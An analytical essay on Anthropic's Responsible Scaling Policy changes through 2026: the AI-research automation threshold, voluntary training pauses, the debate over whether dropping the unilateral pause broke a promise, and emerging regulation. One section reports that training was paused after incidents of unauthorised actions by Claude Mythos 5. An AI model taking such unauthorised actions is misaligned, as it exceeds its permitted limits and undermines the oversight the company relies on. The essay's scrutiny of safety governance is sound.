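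The threshold for automating AI research changed most. In version 3.0, a model met it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automated research and looks likely to lead to further acceleration. If ordinary progress multiplies a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, progress at double the rate multiplies it by 81. Anthropic also decided that the threshold is not met if AI tools make research much faster than it would be without them, but overall progress is steady or slowing for other reasons. It acknowledged that the threshold had proved difficult to define.

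On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. In an August report it had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR reviewed the unredacted version of that report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. The outside review gave the public a much better sense of how close the judgement was. Anthropic's forecasts for future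 models, on which the November finding depends, are still largely secret.

Karnofsky had written that declaring a model over the old policy's corresponding threshold would require a unilateral pause or slowdown. Under version 3.4, the finding instead requires Anthropic to pursue its planned measures, such as ambitious security research and AI monitoring of its own development work, and publish the results subject to outside review. Anthropic must delay only in the competitor scenarios, neither of which seems likely to apply. Three weeks after the filing, Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which makes it hard to have clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

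### Slowing down by choice

Anthropic nevertheless slowed down twice in the second half of 2026. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, one involving unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

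In September, Amodei argued more generally in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up.

In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced the pause in general releases and a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for the next frontier model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, and that it moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier development to safety projects. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*,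 Amodei denied that an incident had caused the delay and said the company would extend it if necessary.

The old policy would have delayed training for much the same reasons. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the steps as "voluntary and unilateral", and the delay has a provisional date rather than a published standard that the safeguards must meet. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development as a whole infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

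Anthropic may also have had other motives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, notes that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community, and that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. The rise suggests that a company can slow down a little without investors punishing it, though a six-week delay is a weak test of Karnofsky's fears about one lasting years. Mowshowitz (2026), a frequent critic of the company, grants in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate" for the systems it is racing to build.

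## Did the authors' framing allow that change, or was a promise broken?

Anthropic followed its own amendment procedure when it adopted version 3.0, and even harsh critics accept that the old text allowed revision. But they object that Anthropic had encouraged people to rely on a pause, and that the power to improve the policy did not include removing its central promise. Karnofsky replies that a voluntary pause was never the policy's purpose.

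### Karnofsky's defence

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says that in 2023 he wanted RSPs to make companies work urgently on safeguards, because missing a public standard would embarrass them. He also wanted RSPs to give regulators tested practices to draw on and bring people closer to agreeing about the risks. He lists a substantial voluntary pause as "not a core goal". He thought a few developers far ahead of everyone else might slow down somewhat because of RSPs, but his other aims did not depend on that or on the commitments being ironclad.

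He also points out that METR's founding post contained an escape clause, and says he never wanted careful companies to slow down alone. Other major projects he has worked on ended up almost unrecognisable from the original pitch, and he expected the same here. He says he would never have agreed that later versions could change only the details.

Karnofsky is an Anthropic employee and is married to the company's president, but much of his October 2023 post, *We're Not Ready*, supports his recollections. He wrote there that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than what companies imposed on themselves. He hoped for a broad consensus on conditional pausing largely because it would make good regulation easier to get. He also feared a "partial pause" in which people worried about the risks left AI development while others raced ahead, which resembles his later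 fear about Anthropic pausing alone. When a commenter quoted the passage on consensus against him in 2026, he replied that someone hoping for voluntary pauses would have made a different argument.

Another passage fits his account less well. Karnofsky wrote that if political support for strict regulation never came, it would be "a major benefit for industry standards to include conditional pauses". He describes roughly this situation in 2026, when he took the general commitment to pause out of Anthropic's policy. In 2023 he also thought the most valuable step was to agree that a pause needed preparing for at all, and that people could revise the conditions from there. A reader would have expected the conditions to change but had good reason to think the commitment to pause would stay, particularly if governments did little.

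One commenter tried to reconcile the two positions by suggesting that Karnofsky may never have thought Anthropic should pause alone, but wanted its policy to include the threat of a pause because the threat would make people work harder. His own account partly fits this. He writes that he doubted anyone could protect model weights from states if powerful AI came soon, but thought it worth agreeing on the goal and eventually "figuring something out" if regulation had not arrived. He did not work at Anthropic then, and he assumed companies would reject what they could not achieve. Still, his account means that at least one person promoting these commitments did not expect companies to keep all of them as written.

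### What Anthropic's employees told people

Some Anthropic employees described the policy in stronger terms. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there who posts as evhub, helped draft it. Less than four weeks after it took effect, he urged people who wanted a pause to get their conditions for ending it written into RSPs, in *RSPs are pauses done right* (evhub, 2023). He described a future in which companies would commit to stop scaling at certain capabilities and resume only when they met safety targets, and governments would then turn these commitments into hard regulation. A company whose models might be able to seize control would be blocked until it showed that it understood them well enough to rule out deception. Hubinger presented this as one way things could go well, not necessarily as what he expected.

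He also thought companies would accept strict conditions more readily if they applied only to future models, because possible future profits are easier to give up than present ones. That is probably true, but it also means a promise gets harder to keep as the models it covers get closer. In the comments, aaguirre, who was defending an open letter that called for a pause, made a related argument that a company that pauses until it believes its models are safe is under competitive pressure both not to pause and to end the pause quickly.

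Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP bound them to the mast. He had been pressing them about a different promise he thought the company had broken, which was not to advance AI capabilities. They disputed that, but told him the RSP was an explicit commitment to which he should hold the company. Habryka also recalls warning people that China would steal the weights of any sufficiently powerful American model. Some replied that this couldn't be right because Anthropic had committed to preventing it. If he remembers correctly, the commitment affected how people outside the company planned for AI risk, even though he considered it unachievable.

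His main public evidence is an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic seemed not to have read the policy. In the 2026 discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Hubinger defended that reply. He wrote that he had described the policy's conditions, and that whether Anthropic might later change them was a separate question. He added that the case for RSPs had always depended on governments turning them into regulation, which he now considered extremely unlikely.

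Habryka compared this to a website that assures a worried user it will never share private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them. He and Hubinger had set up a prediction market on whether the policy would lead to a pause, and he noted that the market made no exception for a change of policy. Hubinger's answer was accurate about the text, but the critic had asked what Anthropic would do, and a full answer would have mentioned that the company could change the conditions.

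Another commenter, aysja, had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but thought most people would not have predicted that it would remove the if-then structure. Aysja wrote that many had understood that structure as the core safety case for RSPs, and that some had relied on it when making career decisions. Karnofsky replied that such claims probably had some truth to them, but that he had seen few specifics about who promised what, or who had made plans as a result. He could not recall coming across such promises himself.

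Most of the evidence for private promises is Habryka's memory, and he is a long-standing critic who had predicted that Anthropic would change its security commitments. But Karnofsky, on the other side, concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic is responsible for that. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers version 3.0, wrote that many of his colleagues' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. Habryka exempts Karnofsky, whose comments to him had been clear and consistent.

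There is a good case that Anthropic broke an informal promise. The text allowed Anthropic to amend the policy, but its employees encouraged people to expect more than the text guaranteed. The case against Karnofsky is much weaker, since he wrote publicly about escape clauses before he joined the company.

### The declaration Anthropic never made

METR's 2023 clause let a company continue past the danger point if it openly declared that its scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic made no such declaration when it amended its policy in February 2026 to give up the pause. At the time, Karnofsky did not think catastrophic risk from current AI systems was high. Anthropic could not honestly have announced an immediate danger it did not believe in, and it had not adopted METR's suggested clause word for word. But because it amended the policy early, Anthropic would no longer face the situation in which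 its own exception required it to acknowledge the risk publicly.

Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the escape clause, and says this would not have been obviously wrong. He argues against it partly because staff would have had two incompatible plans: the achievable goals of the new Roadmap and the far more demanding safeguards of the old policy. Anthropic would have had to tell them emphatically to follow the Roadmap. He also says that a change at the last possible moment would have looked more like a race to the bottom than a principled revision, and that this moment might have come fairly soon.

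He also thinks invoking the clause would have alarmed nobody. Evidence about the danger is likely to stay ambiguous for a long time, so he expects other developers would have concluded that a company can scrap its commitments without consequences once they become inconvenient.

The first two reasons are good arguments for telling people early. The prediction about alarm is harder to assess, because no leading AI company has ever told a government that its own models pose an immediate risk of catastrophe. METR also wanted the clause to make the company take responsibility for continuing and try everything else first. That accountability would have some value even if Karnofsky is right and the public is indifferent. Version 3.0 preserves some of it through the Risk Reports, but Anthropic no longer has to declare its scaling unsafe before continuing.

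Commenters also disagreed about whether Anthropic had exhausted the alternatives. One, I.M.J. McInnis, argued that political will partly depends on what leading developers tell the public, and that Amodei had used his essays to dismiss the possibility of a pause. Another replied that Anthropic had supported regulation, funded political groups that favour it, and opposed a moratorium on state AI laws. Those are real acts of advocacy, but none of them is a call for governments to halt development.

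The amendment may also send the message Karnofsky hoped to avoid. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will treat it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without putting adequate measures in their place.

### METR's reaction

METR's Chris Painter, who had helped frame the 2023 post, told TIME that Anthropic believed it had to shift its safety plans into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He took this as further evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He liked the emphasis on transparent risk reports and on roadmaps that outsiders can verify. But he worried that without clear thresholds the danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

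In a broader criticism, Habryka estimated that around 60% of the AI safety community's talent and money had moved toward if-then commitments and the tests they need, a strategy he now considered dead. Karnofsky thought this overstated how much of the work on evaluations depended on such commitments. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, responded by describing METR's aims without mentioning a pause. She wants METR to keep AI catastrophe from taking the world by surprise, to be an independent source of expertise, and to "explain not persuade". She believed these aims had been fairly constant, but said that her memory was not great and that she might once have put more emphasis on conditional commitments. METR did emphasize them more in 2023, when it made readiness to pause part of its standard for a good policy.

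METR, too, reviews Anthropic's risk reports and needs the company's cooperation to see unredacted material, which could make its staff reluctant to accuse Anthropic of bad faith. It also has reason not to dwell on the failure of an idea it helped launch. Painter's remarks show that he saw a real loss in the change. METR hasn't said that Anthropic broke a promise, but given these interests, that is weak evidence that Anthropic didn't.

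### What "binding" can mean

A policy can bind a company because the law enforces it, because changing it takes effort inside the company, or because breaking or loosening it damages the company's reputation. People on both sides of this dispute often use "binding" without saying which they mean.

When critics ask what a revisable commitment is worth, Karnofsky points mostly to the internal effort needed to revise it. He pushed for the rewrite for about a year, and says "we can revise anytime" is not remotely accurate. That effort is a meaningful obstacle to a hasty change, but Anthropic's own board had the final say, and the delay did not stop a change that the company's leaders wanted.

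Karnofsky would like people to judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption against loosening, though a company can't easily control how a revision affects its reputation. He thinks rigid commitments can divert safety-minded staff from more useful work, tempt others to follow the letter of a rule and ignore its spirit, and provoke a backlash against safety in general. He wants the most risk reduction for a given amount of "business pain".

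This advice is sensible for technical details such as how often to run a test, but less convincing for a promise to pause. The main reason to make such a promise in advance is that a company may later face commercial pressure to continue, and may sincerely persuade itself that continuing is right. If outsiders then ask only whether the new plan looks good, the earlier promise adds nothing. Karnofsky's first aim for RSPs also depends on reputation, because a public standard motivates people only if falling short of it is embarrassing.

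Companies' safety commitments have gained some legal force since 2023. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its published framework. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. But the developer decides most of what its framework contains. A company that wants to drop a safeguard can amend the framework, publish its reasons, and comply with the new text, so the law does little to stop it from openly abandoning a commitment, though it makes quietly ignoring one riskier. Anthropic publishes a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and, in version 3.4 of the RSP, still calls the RSP its "voluntary framework".

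Even this law may not last. In an executive order published in December (Federal Register, 2025), President Trump called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy and ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws. The Justice Department set up the task force the following month, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic signed in 2025, goes further. It gives providers of the most capable models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Each signatory writes a safety framework, gives the EU's AI Office access to it, and explains later changes. Each also promises to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the model's systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic can't delete this promise by rewriting its RSP, because the promise is in the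 Code. Anthropic could still adopt a looser definition of acceptable risk, which the Code largely leaves to each company, but it would have to justify that definition to a regulator that can impose fines under the Act.

### From voluntary policies to regulation

In his Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky expected companies to try out voluntary commitments first, with outside audits and regulation to follow as the practices matured. By December 2026 all three existed in some form, but regulation still did not determine when a company must stop.

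Karnofsky thinks RSPs influenced legislation. Much of the most promising regulation that has passed or come close to passing requires companies to have something like an RSP. But he wrote in February 2026 that lawmakers had not come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or pauses under specified conditions. The EU Code's rule about acceptable risk is a partial exception. He recalls that companies and METR developed RSPs when hopes for strict regulation were near their peak, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit and a US executive order on AI. Anyone who extrapolated from those months would have expected much more regulation by 2026.

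The US government has since relied mainly on requests. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government early access to their models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the final version allowed 30 days for this voluntary review, down from 90 in an earlier draft.

Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire some auditors before those standards are ready. The arrangement carries out an accord the companies signed with Trump in September, which is also voluntary. It could help outsiders see whether companies follow their policies, but it does not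 prevent the companies from changing those policies.

The slow progress of regulation is central to Hubinger's defence of the new policy, but Karnofsky gives it less weight. He says the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery, and that the rewrite was mainly a response to design flaws he had wanted to fix since February 2025. His account makes the timing harder to defend, because Anthropic kept the commitment to pause unilaterally in a policy outsiders were relying on for about a year after Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had come to think that commitment was a mistake.
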